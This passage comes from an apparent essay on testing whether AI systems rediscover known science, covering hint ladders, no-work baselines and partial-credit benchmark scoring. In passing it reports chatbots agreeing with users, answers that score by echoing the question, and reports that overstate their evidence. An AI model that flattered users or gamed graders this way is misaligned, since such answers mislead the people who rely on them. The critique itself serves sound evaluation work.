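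The chat version of talkie has the same weakness as GPT-1900, because Claude models helped to train it. One judged its answers, and another took part in the practice conversations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and that an earlier, smaller version was "speaking in listicles" after the training, much as Hla's model learned to list conclusions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, therefore doubts that the chat model counts as pure. The base model had no such help. Likelihood measures have the practical advantage that they can be used on the base model, because they work even if a model has never learned to answer questions.

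### Kepler's problem as a nanocircuit

No vintage model could be tested on Kepler's discoveries, because far too little text survives from before 1609 to train one. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha instead gave a modern model the problem without the context. He simulated two planets orbiting a star for 30 years, with orbits similar but not identical to those of Earth and Mars, in case the model recognised the periods. He recorded the directions of the star, the outer planet and a fixed star like Polaris as seen from the inner planet, and gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 unlabelled observations.

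In the prompt, Panchekha described the data as coming from a "nanocircuit" experiment with three probes and said that the underlying model was "extremely simple, almost geometrical". Kepler had no such assurance, though he did expect geometry in the heavens, and his data were fewer and about ten times less precise. But he knew that he was looking at planets, that his numbers were directions in the sky, and that Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre. Because Panchekha added hints but withheld what Kepler knew, the test could be easier or harder than Kepler's problem.

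The ChatGPT test answers one objection to BACON, which received finished columns of distances and periods, because ChatGPT had to work out what the columns were. It tried circles with different centres, found repeating cycles in the data, and then combined two circles. After 67 minutes it described the system as "a rotating ray / breathing-orbit system". Panchekha judged this a failure, and it clearly is one, since nothing in the summary resembles planets on elliptical orbits.

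The final report does contain an ellipse, but for the wrong body. ChatGPT found that the readings for the fixed star lie on an ellipse with a half-width of 0.736 degrees in height and 1.368 degrees in compass direction. The ellipse is really a circle, because at a height of 57.4 degrees above the horizon the coordinates stretch compass directions by a factor of 1/cos 57.4°, or 1.86, and 0.736 × 1.86 is 1.37. A judge that searched the report for the word "ellipse" would have given credit for an effect of the coordinates.

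Panchekha graded the final answer strictly but the earlier steps more generously. ChatGPT noticed that the outer planet's readings repeat every 2.1 time units. He took this for the planet's orbital period, Kepler's key insight, and called the model "shockingly close to success". The real Mars orbits the Sun in 1.88 years but takes 2.14 years to return to the same position relative to the Sun as seen from the Earth, a cycle ancient astronomers knew. Since the simulated planet was similar to Mars, ChatGPT had almost certainly found the equivalent of the 2.14-year cycle. Kepler's method depended on the 1.88-year period, because he compared observations made one Martian year apart, when Mars was back in the same place but the Earth was not.

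He also called the model's insight "Copernican" because the model had added two circles together. If the Earth and Mars move in circles around the Sun, adding the circles does give the direction of Mars from the Earth. But Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, also adds two circles, a small one whose centre travels around a large one. The two systems can give identical directions for Mars, so we can't tell from the calculation alone which one the model was using, if either.

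Panchekha then told ChatGPT that it had failed and that the answer was a spherical transformation of the sum of two ellipses. After another 41 minutes, it replied that the data supported this answer well and that it now preferred it to its own description, although it could not recover the transformation. Like a high likelihood, this reply shows at most that the model rates the answer as plausible once someone else has stated it, and perhaps not even that, because chatbots often agree with their users. Panchekha could have checked whether ChatGPT would also endorse a wrong answer by proposing one first, such as the sum of a circle and a square.

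## Experiments that vary how much the solver is told

Panchekha tested ChatGPT on Kepler's problem, first giving it unlabelled numbers and then the answer itself. Most rediscovery tests use a single prompt somewhere between these extremes, so readers can't tell how much the prompt contributed to a success. A tester can find out by building a hint ladder, which means running the same problem with several different amounts of help, starting a new session for each attempt, and reporting the success rate at each level.

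### A ladder for Gettier's argument

This hint ladder is for Gettier's argument that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. The rates are invented, and each comes from 40 imaginary attempts graded with the three-part rubric for that argument.

| Level | Prompt | Successes | Rate | Hint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "What does it take for a person to know something?" | 2 of 40 | 5% | – |
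| Discoverer's context | The same question, with Ayer's and Chisholm's definitions | 6 of 40 | 15% | Baseline |
| Pointed question | The definitions, and "Are these conditions sufficient?" | 18 of 40 | 45% | 30 points |
| Conclusion given | "Describe a justified true belief that is not knowledge." | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55 points |
| Mechanism named | The same request, adding that the person's evidence should be unconnected with what makes the belief true | 38 of 40 | 95% | 80 points |

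The hint gain is the rate with the hint minus the rate without it. For the pointed question, this is 45% − 15% = 30 percentage points. The 15% is the rate when the solver is given Ayer's and Chisholm's definitions, which are not a hint because Gettier had read them. Subtracting the 5% for the bare question would count those definitions as help from the tester, even though every philosopher could read them in 1963.

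Both rates are uncertain, and so is the gain. If p₁ is the rate with the hint, p₀ the rate without it and n the number of attempts at each level, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

The margin of error here is about 19 points, so the true gain from the pointed question could be between 11 and 49 points. Measuring a small gain takes far more than 40 attempts.

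The prompts at the last two levels state Gettier's conclusion, so a success there isn't a rediscovery. They are still worth running to check whether the system can write out the argument and whether the grader recognises it. If only half the attempts succeeded even when the prompt named the mechanism, a low success rate at the other levels might be due to clumsy writing or a strict grader.

### What a story is worth to people

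Psychologists have measured how much hints help people for decades, often with what Novick and Holyoak (1991) call the "hint/no-hint paradigm". The design comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), a set of five experiments on a puzzle by Karl Duncker. In the puzzle, a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays harm neither. The target solution, "dispersion", is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up only where they meet.

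Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. He sends a small group down each road, and they all reach the fortress together.

| What participants had | Experiment | Participants | Found the dispersion solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | Second | 50 | 8% |
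| A less similar story, with advice that it might help | Second | 45 | 49% |
| The fortress story, with the same advice | Second | 47 | 76% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, no advice | Fourth | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories, with advice that one might help | Fourth | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story alone, no advice | Fifth | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people, after the advice | Fifth | 17 | 76% |

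In the second experiment, the fortress story with the advice had a hint gain of 68 points, including partial solutions. Two scorers, who did not know which story a participant had read, counted a solution as complete if it had weak rays arriving from different directions at the same time. A partial solution needed only the different directions. If only complete solutions count, the rates are 57% with the fortress story and 8% without a story, and the gain falls to 49 points. Only people who had received the hint gave partial solutions.

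The less similar story had the same roads and the same division of the army, but the general only wanted to put on a parade that the whole country could see. It raised the solution rate by 41 points. Gick and Holyoak also showed other students a list of possible solutions and asked how likely each story was to suggest each one. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two stories, though only 17 students rated each. A tester who reads a prompt and decides that it gives little away is in the same position as these students, and may misjudge a hint just as badly.

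The fourth experiment separated having the information from knowing that it was relevant. Participants memorised three stories, believing it was a memory test. They then attempted the radiation problem, and some also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint. That sentence alone raised the rate from 20% to 92%, although both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Even the 20% may be too high, because two of the three people it represents gave partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

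The groups were small, but later work supports the pattern. According to Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak's (2001) summary of this line of experiments, about 10% of participants solved the problem with no story, and about 30% solved it with a story they had to connect to the problem themselves. Roughly another 50% succeeded once the experimenters told them to use the story. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 comparison and again found that the hint significantly improved performance.

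A clue can also help when nobody points it out. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve problems did better on them after coming across an analogous clue, even though the researchers had not told them it was relevant. A tester therefore can't assume that a useful detail in a long prompt is harmless just because the prompt doesn't draw attention to it.

Alfred Russel Wallace had to make such a connection himself. In 1858, during a fever, he recalled Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which he had read more than a decade earlier, and saw how it could explain the origin of species. A tester who gives a model that essay with a question about species also supplies the connection. The bibliographies in Chen and colleagues' test do this to a lesser extent, because every listed work is there for a reason. Mixing in irrelevant papers, as with the two unrelated stories,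 would bring the task closer to the discoverer's.

A related problem can also serve as a hint when its solution isn't given. In Gick and Holyoak's third experiment, 45 students read about the general's difficulty, suggested their own ways to take the fortress, and then tried the radiation problem after being advised to use the earlier problem. Twelve of them (27%) found the dispersion solution, compared with 8% of the students in the second experiment who were given no story. Lupsasca's warm-up question may have helped GPT-5 Pro in a similar way.

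The stories also reduced the number of other solutions students proposed. In the second experiment, students without a story proposed an average of 2.1 solutions besides dispersion, while those with the fortress story proposed 1.2. Among students without a story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those with the fortress story. So a hint that improves a system's result on a rediscovery test may also make the system less likely to propose a good alternative.

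These comparisons can only measure the effect of hints that differ between groups. Every participant learned from the problem statement that weak rays are harmless, which is a large part of the solution. In the first experiment, some participants who weren't given a story asked whether the problem had a solution. Rediscovery prompts usually imply that one exists, and if they do so at every hint level, comparing the levels can't show how much that helps.

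### When the question contains the answer

A simpler check for language models is to measure how well they do without working on the problem. Liu, Li and Wang (2025) used this check in *GenoMAS* when they tested their system of AI agents on DiscoveryBench, another group's benchmark. Each task supplies a dataset and a question, and the system has to analyse the data and state a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues used the 20 public biology tasks, which concern the evolution of freshwater fish and how non-native plants reach new regions.

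The benchmark's Hypothesis Matching Score runs from 0 to 100. An LLM judge compares the system's hypothesis with the correct one on three points: the context in which it holds, the variables it relates and the relationship between them. If a hypothesis named the right plants and variables but got the relationship backwards, it would match on the first two points and fail on the third.

For the no-work baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the code in the full system, gave a single answer without analyzing the data. On nine of the 20 tasks, it scored about 70 by echoing the question. Many of the questions name the variables, and some suggest the direction of the relationship. If a question asks whether garden plants spread faster than crops, a model that answers "garden plants spread faster than crops" gets the context and variables right by copying them, and has a fair chance of getting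 the relationship right.

On the other 11 tasks, the baseline scored about 1.5 and the full GenoMAS system scored 29.4. The baseline's average over all 20 tasks works out to about 32, so a system could score that high without making any discoveries.

Liu and colleagues call the 11 tasks "discovery-requiring", but they chose them because the baseline had failed on them. Sorting tasks by a system's results makes them look like two different kinds even if they are all alike. Suppose a guess at any of the 20 tasks had a 45% chance of scoring 70 and otherwise scored about 1.5. Guesses would typically succeed on nine tasks and fail on 11, and sorting the tasks by those results would produce the same gap. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs of the judge, which reduces the noise in the scoring but not the luck in the answers.

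The wording of the questions is a good reason to think the division is at least partly real. A new set of no-work answers to the same 20 questions could test this. If the division is real, the two groups should again score about 70 and 1.5, but if it was luck, both should move towards 32. Until someone runs this check, 1.5 is a poor estimate of what a guess would score on the 11 tasks, because the selection guaranteed a low figure.

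The comparisons between systems that did analyse the data are more informative, because Liu and colleagues did not select the tasks by those systems' results. A simpler agent that could only debug its own code scored 13.6. GenoMAS scored 11.1 without its planning stage, 18 points lower than with it. Liu and colleagues say planning helps because it leads the system to control for confounding variables, as the analyses behind the correct hypotheses did. They also state that no prompt contained the answers, but a planning instruction that favoured this kind of analysis could still hint at the method.

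The scores also need careful reading, because the judge gave only 85 when Liu and colleagues had it compare the correct hypothesis with itself. They describe this as well calibrated, but two identical texts should score 100. If 85 is the practical maximum, the baseline's 70 on the nine tasks is more than four fifths of that maximum.

### Hints that a no-work baseline misses

A no-work baseline can expose a prompt that contains the answer, but not one that only makes the search easier, because the baseline involves no search.

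Suppose a dataset has 100 variables and the discovery is that two of them are related. There are 4,950 possible pairs. A prompt that mentions five of the variables, including the right two, reduces these to ten, so a system that tests pairs one by one has 495 times fewer to test. A baseline that guesses can make the prompt seem to give little away, because it will still choose the wrong pair 90% of the time. BACON's developers went further and supplied only the two variables that mattered.

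To measure this kind of help, a tester has to run the system with different prompts. In this example, the hint gain would be the success rate with the five variables named minus the rate with all 100 listed with equal emphasis. Both conditions should have the same limit on time or number of tests. Without a limit, the system could eventually try all 4,950 pairs, and the hint would seem to make no difference.

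*MOOSE-Chem* (2024) reports two such changes to the prompt of a system that proposes chemistry hypotheses. In one step, the system searches earlier work for an "inspiration", an idea from outside the problem's immediate background that could lead to a new hypothesis. The hit ratio measures how often the search finds the inspirations behind the real discovery. Adding a survey of the field to the prompt improved retrieval considerably.

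The other change was to replace a strict version of the background, which left out information related to the inspiration, with a looser version that included some of it. Surprisingly, this slightly lowered the hit ratio. The researchers attribute the drop to their prompt, which asked for inspirations that were not too similar to the background. They think mentioning related information therefore discouraged the model from choosing the right one. If they are right, telling a system more can make it do worse, and a hint gain can be negative.

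Neither change gives the system the inspiration. An experiment that did would compare a prompt containing a hundred papers, one of them the inspiration, with a prompt containing only that paper. The difference in results would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the right source. Any failures with the single paper would show how hard it is to get from the source to the discovery. This matters for verdicts on rediscovery because a system could be very good at combining two ideas it is given but unable to identify which two to combine.

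### What the discoverer already had

Removing every hint can make a test unfairly hard. If Duncker's problem did not mention that weak rays are harmless, a participant without medical knowledge would have little reason to think of dividing the rays. In MOOSE-Chem, the survey helped a great deal, and chemists working on the problem would presumably have known the earlier methods in their field. A system that failed without such a survey might lack the chemists' background knowledge rather than their ability to find the idea.

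Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, try to avoid both mistakes in a benchmark of 988 cases from science, finance and other fields. Each case starts from a finished document, such as a research paper or an accident report, and an AI agent reconstructs what investigators could have known before reaching a conclusion. The reconstruction must contain enough facts to support a substantial hypothesis but leave out the conclusion, the hypothesis itself and any explanation added with hindsight. For scientific cases, the agent combines literature from before the discovery.

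A second agent checks whether the text reveals the withheld hypothesis and whether there is enough evidence to support it. If a case fails, the first agent revises it. Human experts reviewed 60 cases. They judged all 60 open enough and 95% informative enough, and 92% passed every check.

This is a sensible standard for a fair prompt, but the agent that prepares the prompt works from the finished document. It could keep the three observations that mattered and leave out a dozen that led nowhere. A check for leaked hypotheses would not catch this, because the prompt would never state the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues don't claim to recover exactly what people knew at the time, and they mainly use the cases to rank models. Selecting observations this way matters less for a ranking, where every model receives the same text, than for a claim that a model rediscovered something.

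Patent examiners face a similar difficulty when describing the problem an invention solved, and European rules forbid them to include pointers to the solution. For a rediscovery test, someone who doesn't know the target advance could choose background material from what was available at the time. The tester could then compare the system's success rate with that material to its success rate with material chosen by an expert who knows the advance. The difference would be the hint gain from choosing the material in hindsight.

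## Benchmarks that score partial matches to published findings

Several recent benchmarks set research questions whose answers have already been published and compare AI systems' outputs with those findings. Complete matches are uncommon, so the scores depend heavily on how much credit partly correct outputs get.

### Counting claims

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns 30 studies of how language models behave into tasks for AI agents. The agent receives a study's research question, the datasets and the measure to use, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. It has to design an experiment, write the code, run it and report what it found. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published finding is that accuracy follows a U-shape, high when the information is at the beginning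 or the end and lowest in the middle.

To score a conclusion, an LLM first splits it into atomic claims, each of which makes a single assertion, such as "accuracy is lowest in the middle". It does the same with the passage of the paper that reports the finding. An LLM judge then looks for matches between the two lists, which give three figures:

- precision = the agent's claims that match ÷ all the agent's claims
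- recall = the paper's claims that the agent found ÷ all the paper's claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. An agent with a precision of 100% and a recall of 20% gets an F1 of 33%, where an ordinary average would be 60%. An agent therefore gains little by listing dozens of guesses, because extra guesses raise recall but lower precision.

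An agent can match most of a paper's claims and still miss the finding. Suppose the paper's passage splits into three claims: accuracy is high at the beginning, lower in the middle and high again at the end. An agent reports that accuracy is high at the beginning, lower in the middle and lowest at the end. Two of its three claims match two of the paper's three, so its F1 is 67. But it has described a steady decline, and the discovery was the U-shape. One of the tested agents made roughly this mistake when it overlooked a slight recovery at the end.

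The definition of a match also favours vague claims. An agent's claim counts if it follows from one of the paper's claims. "Accuracy depends on position" could count because it follows from the U-shape, even though it only repeats the question. The judge also considers whether the two claims are equivalent, which may prevent the worst cases. Requiring the paper's claim to follow from the agent's instead would exclude vague claims but allow exaggerated ones, such as "every model has a U-shape on every task". Requiring each claim to follow from the other would exclude both kinds.

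Some of the questions come close to stating the answer. One asks whether adding more LLM-generated detail to simulated people makes simulations of a population worse, and the four agents' average scores on it were between 59 and 89. Another asks whether models assume that people behave more rationally than they do, which is the finding stated in the source paper's title. A no-work baseline, like the one Liu and colleagues ran on DiscoveryBench, would show what score an agent could get by answering "yes".

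The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 over three runs of each task. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and the open-source agent OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Wang and colleagues ran most of these experiments in August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

An average of 46.7 could mean that the agent usually finds about half of each result, or that it finds everything about half the time. Both patterns occur. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which fits two perfect scores and a zero. On another, it averaged 62.9 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so it was partly right every time. The share of runs above a fixed score would be a better measure of how often agents rediscover a finding.

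### What the human check covered

Wang and colleagues also compared their automatic evaluation with human judgement, and report a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. These figures cover only the first step of the evaluation, which splits agents' conclusions into claims. A human annotator and the program each did this, and annotators compared the two lists. The figures don't measure whether the judge was right to match an agent's claim with the paper's, which decides whether the agent gets credit for a rediscovery.

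The annotators also seem to have been lenient. In one published example, the human list includes the claim that accuracy recovers slightly when the information comes last, which is the second arm of the U. The program's list has no such claim, only advice to put key content at the beginning. The annotators counted these as a match and gave the program a perfect score.

### When an agent contradicts the paper

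An agent may also find something true that the paper doesn't report. To see how often this happened, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four groups. "Contradictory" claims conflict with the published finding, "unrelated" ones don't address the question, "overgeneralized" ones go beyond the evidence, and "alternative" ones are plausible but lack support in the original results. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were alternative, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that most unmatched claims are errors.

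This scoring assumes that a claim is wrong if it contradicts the paper. Contradictory claims made up 42% to 71% of the unmatched ones, and some of them may accurately report what an agent's experiment showed. In one task, for example, agents had to determine whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. One agent removed racial cues from the notes of 100 patients, added back one label at a time and compared the predictions. It found no significant differences, whereas the published study had found bias. The agent's evidence was weak because it could use only 182 of the model's 500 replies, but a much better experiment with the same result would get no more credit.

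The reference statement for this task adds to the problem. The question was about predicted costs and length of stay, but the version of the statement that Wang and colleagues print in their error analysis is about recommendations for expensive procedures and differences in how the model perceived patients. An agent could therefore answer the question correctly without matching anything in the statement.

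Findings about language models can also go out of date. Another task comes from the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. An agent tried self-correction with GPT-4o on 30 school maths problems, and accuracy rose from 63% to 97%. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but a newer model could have an ability that older ones lacked. A grader with only the old finding would mark the new result as an error.

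### Strict rediscovery in AInstein

Mishra and colleagues score the idea as a whole instead of counting claims. They rewrote the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, as problems without solutions, and asked models to propose a method for each one. An LLM judge then compared the proposal with the original abstract on a scale from 0 to 5. The top half of the scale matters most:

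| Score | What the proposal has in common with the paper |
|---|---|
| 5 | It directly states the core idea or main method |
| 4 | It has the main idea, with small differences in approach or implementation |
| 3 | It shares key ideas but diverges notably, or covers only part of the problem |

Only a 5 counts as a strict rediscovery, which the best combination of models achieved on 19.1% of the problems. The judge also rated whether each proposal solved the problem, regardless of how the paper had solved it, and the same combination succeeded on 74.1%. The threshold for success on this second rating is less clear, because Mishra and colleagues give it as 4 when describing the method but label the results as using 5.

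The strict threshold excludes proposals that many people would call rediscoveries. Merton's definition requires functional equivalence, and a proposal with the main idea and a slightly different implementation might well meet it, but would score a 4 and count as a failure. Mishra and colleagues publish no rediscovery rate for scores of 4 and above, so the share of proposals that contain the published idea could be well over 19%.

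This matters for their main conclusion that models which often succeed but rarely rediscover the published solution must be solving problems rather than recalling answers. Some successes that scored below 5 may be the published idea in a slightly different form, and others may not work, since nobody implemented the proposals. The gap between 74% and 19% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models found a valid alternative.

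One of their examples of a full rediscovery also shows how much a problem statement can reveal. The problem was to design a memory that can retrieve hierarchical data, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". The published solution uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows exponentially with distance, as the number of branches in a tree can grow with depth. Two models independently proposed it. But machine learning researchers had used hyperbolic space for tree-like data since at least 2017, so a statement that rules out Euclidean space makes it an obvious choice. The models still had to apply it to this kind of memory, but that is a smaller step than the score of 5 suggests.

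The rediscovery score was stable between judges, although two judges can agree and both be wrong. With a second judge model, the best combination's rediscovery rate fell from 19.1% to 17.9%, while its success rate rose from 74.1% to 84.1%. For one weaker model, the success rate rose from 43.8% to 67.0%, while the rediscovery rate stayed at about 8%. A judge probably has less freedom when comparing a proposal with a specific text than when deciding whether the proposal would work.

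Mishra and colleagues also had 20 AI researchers compare models' proposals with published solutions without knowing which was which. The researchers judged which was more feasible, which better solved the problem and which was more original. They did not judge whether the two contained the same idea, so their judgments can't be used to check the rediscovery score. They do offer some support for the success score, since the researchers preferred the models' proposals as solutions in 73.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the researchers often disagreed with one another about which solution was better, with agreement of only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

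### Counting patterns in a dataset

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) uses recall without precision to evaluate a system that looks for patterns in wildlife records. The system receives observations from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of species with the date and location, but it isn't given a question. It proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and keeps those that pass statistical tests on two separate portions of the data.

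Zhao and colleagues compared the claims that passed the tests with patterns from the ecological literature. The system found 8 of 9 patterns in a set of 800 observations and 8 of 12 in a set of 50,000. It proposed about 100 hypotheses per run, and 73% passed the tests on the smaller set, leaving roughly 73 claims to compare with the nine patterns. If exactly one claim matched each of the eight patterns found, precision would be 8 ÷ 73, or 11%, and F1 would be about 20.

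That F1 would be unfair to the system, because a claim can be true without being one of the nine on the list. Zhao and colleagues instead report the share of hypotheses that passed the statistical tests, which measures the extra claims against the data. They acknowledge that a system could raise this share by proposing obvious hypotheses. The two figures work better together, since obvious hypotheses usually won't match the more complicated patterns on the list.

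Measuring recall also requires a rule for when a claim matches a pattern. One option is to score each claim 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. This is quick to use, but the grader also needs a rule for claims that are more general than the target. For example, one pattern on the list is that sightings of monarch butterflies move north during spring and summer. A system might claim that "butterflies appear further north in summer". That includes monarchs, which is a reason to give it 2, but it leaves out the species whose migration is the point of the finding, and it may be false of other butterflies. If general claims can get full marks, "animals appear further north in summer" could earn 2 points for every northward migration on the list.

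Totals can be misleading here, as with the rubric for Gettier's argument, because two half-found patterns give the same total (2) as one complete pattern.

The literature is also a problematic source of targets because the models were probably trained on it. A model trained on descriptions of monarch migration can propose it at once, and the data will confirm it. To find out whether this prior knowledge could produce false discoveries, Zhao and colleagues reversed five well-known relationships in the data. For example, they moved 70% of the fungus sightings to spring, although fungi mostly fruit in autumn. Many of the system's hypotheses still came from the model's general knowledge. However, the statistical tests rejected most proposals, and the remaining discoveries matched the altered data.

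This is good evidence that the tests kept false claims out, but it doesn't show that the system would have found 8 of 9 patterns without knowing where to look. Recall of the five reversed patterns would be a cleaner measure, because prior knowledge would mislead the model.

### A correct law without the evidence

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* by inventing the laws that models had to discover. They built 15 simulated rooms with balls and boxes and changed one law of physics in 14 of them. In one room, a force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing an object switches the force off for ten units of time. Without being told that anything is unusual, a model has up to 100 turns to move objects and build instruments, then writes a report.

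An LLM judge applies two tests to the report, which must pass both to count as a discovery. The correctness test requires the report to identify the altered law, the objects it affects, the conditions under which it operates, and any constants that the model could have measured. Identifying only some of these earns no credit. The report may propose a different mechanism if it predicts the same results for every experiment possible in the room, which gives the judge a fairly clear way to recognise reformulations. The evidence test requires the recorded experiments to support every claim in the report, at the level of certainty the report expresses.

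| Model | Correct law | Supported by evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The percentages are consistent with 42 reports per model, three for each altered room. If that is the count, GPT-6 Astra identified the law in eight reports and Claude Opus 5 in seven, so nearly all of the difference between their discovery rates comes from the evidence rule. None of the other ten models made a discovery by this standard.

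A discovery rate of zero could mean that Opus 5 guessed the laws, but the evidence rule is also very strict, since one unsupported sentence fails a whole report. Longer reports are therefore more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of adequate support, a report with five claims would pass 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12%. Checking the evidence for the law separately would show whether Opus 5 had discovered it and then overstated something else. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models with the highest evidence scores all came from OpenAI. Repeating the scoring with another company's judge could show whether this affected the result.

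Astra failed in a different way. In one room, it established that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Half a mark would be reasonable, but the two separate scores are more informative because they show that Astra's reports were usually well supported and usually incomplete.

The fifteenth room has ordinary physics, so there is nothing to discover. The judge still rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it, because they claimed an altered law or gave unsupported explanations of ordinary behaviour. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. A benchmark built only from published findings has no such case, so it can't measure how often a system claims a discovery when there is nothing to find.

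Yang and colleagues also tested Astra with a hint, telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue about each room. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, a hint gain of 12 points. With 42 reports in each condition, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the true gain could be zero. Astra still failed in more than two thirds of the attempts with a clue, which suggests that noticing something odd was only part of the difficulty.

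### One wrong exponent

When the target is an equation, a program can measure how far an answer is from it. PHYBench, a 2025 benchmark of physics problems, turns the answer and the correct formula into trees, with operations at the branching points and variables and numbers at the tips. It counts how many parts of one tree must change to produce the other, then divides by the size of the correct tree to get a relative distance, r. The score is 100 for an exact match and 60 − 100r for other answers, with a minimum of 0.

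Under Newton's law of gravitation, two masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. The formula's tree has seven parts: a multiplication, G, M, m, a power, r and the exponent −2. Each wrong answer below needs one change, so each has a relative distance of 1/7 and a score of 60 − 14, or 46.

| Answer | Score | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| GMm/r² | 100 | Newton's law |
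| GMm/r³ | 46 | A slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it |
| −GMm/r² | 46 | Masses repel each other, if a positive force means attraction |
| 2GMm/r² | 46 | The same law, if G is a constant that still has to be measured |

If either of the first two mistakes were true, the solar system could not exist. The last doesn't matter to someone looking for the form of the law, because the measured value of G would be half as large. The score can't distinguish these mistakes because it depends on the number of changes, not their consequences.

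This kind of partial credit suits exam questions better than rediscovery tests. A student who loses a factor of 2 at the end of a long derivation has shown most of the required skill, and the formula is probably close to the right one. In a rediscovery test, a system that gets the exponent wrong may have missed the discovery itself. People before Newton had already suggested that the Sun attracts the planets, and the hard question was how the force changes with distance.

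A reformulation can also lose marks. Replacing the mass M with density times volume leaves a formula's predictions unchanged but makes it longer and puts its expression tree far from the original's. A tester can prevent this by naming the permitted variables in the question, as BACON's developers did in effect, but that is a hint. Comparing predictions, as Yang and colleagues' judge does, avoids the problem. At twice the distance, the inverse-square law predicts a quarter of the force however it is written, while the inverse-cube law predicts an eighth.

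### One answer under three rules

The differences between the rules are easiest to see on a single case. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, worked out why so many women in his hospital died of childbed fever. Suppose a reference statement for his discovery splits into five claims:

1. More women die in the clinic run by doctors than in the one run by midwives.
2. The doctors dissect corpses before they examine the women.
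3. They carry matter from the corpses to the women on their hands.
4. This matter causes the fever.
5. Washing it off prevents deaths.

The first two were known before Semmelweis made his discovery. An all-components rule might therefore require only the last three. Now suppose a model gives this invented answer:

> More women die in the doctors' clinic than in the midwives'. The doctors examine their patients after dissecting corpses. Foul air from the dissecting room causes the fever. Better ventilation would save lives.

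Two of the answer's four claims match the reference, so its precision is 50%. They cover two of the five reference claims, so its recall is 40%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. On the three-point scale, a grader would probably give the answer 1, because it connects the fever with the dissecting room. It fails under the all-components rule because it has none of the three required claims. Many doctors of the time already blamed bad air for disease, so a colleague of Semmelweis could have said almost everything in the answer.

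The table compares it with two other invented answers. One gives only claims 3, 4 and 5. The other adds nine claims about the hospital that the reference statement doesn't mention.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Three-point scale | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foul air | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% | 44 | 1 | Fail |
| Hands, short | 3/3 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% | 75 | 2 | Pass |
| Hands, long | 3/12 = 25% | 3/5 = 60% | 35 | 2 | Pass |

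Claim F1 scores the foul-air answer higher than a long but complete rediscovery. The other two rules get the order right here, but the three-point scale depends on what the grader counts as partial, and a strict grader could reasonably give the foul-air answer 0. The all-components rule would fail an answer that explained everything except the washing, although Semmelweis's main insight was that the doctors' hands carried the disease.

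Partial credit is useful when each component was new at the time and the tester reports the components separately. If three systems fail the all-components rule, the separate scores can still show that one identified the hands and the others blamed the air. Partial credit can also show progress between versions of a system long before any version succeeds completely.

Partial-match scoring rewards background knowledge when the reference statement includes things that the discoverer's contemporaries already knew, as papers and abstracts usually do. A tester can measure this effect by scoring a text that contains only this background knowledge. Claims 1 and 2 alone have a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, which gives an F1 of 57. That is higher than the foul-air answer's score, though stating these two claims requires no discovery.

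Removing those two claims from the reference statement reduces both scores to 0 and raises the short correct answer's score to 100. The long correct answer's score rises only to 40, because its nine extra claims still count against it. The tester would have to check the extra claims against evidence about the hospital to find out whether they are mistakes.

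## Experiments on people who already know the answer

Even with a scoring rule, someone must decide whether an output contains a claim, and that person usually knows the answer. A grader who has just read Semmelweis's theory may take "foul air from the dissecting room" as a rough description of contaminated hands, although the output never mentions hands. Psychologists have studied two errors that could contribute to this. People who know an answer tend to overestimate how predictable it was and how clearly a faint signal conveys it.

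### The war in Nepal

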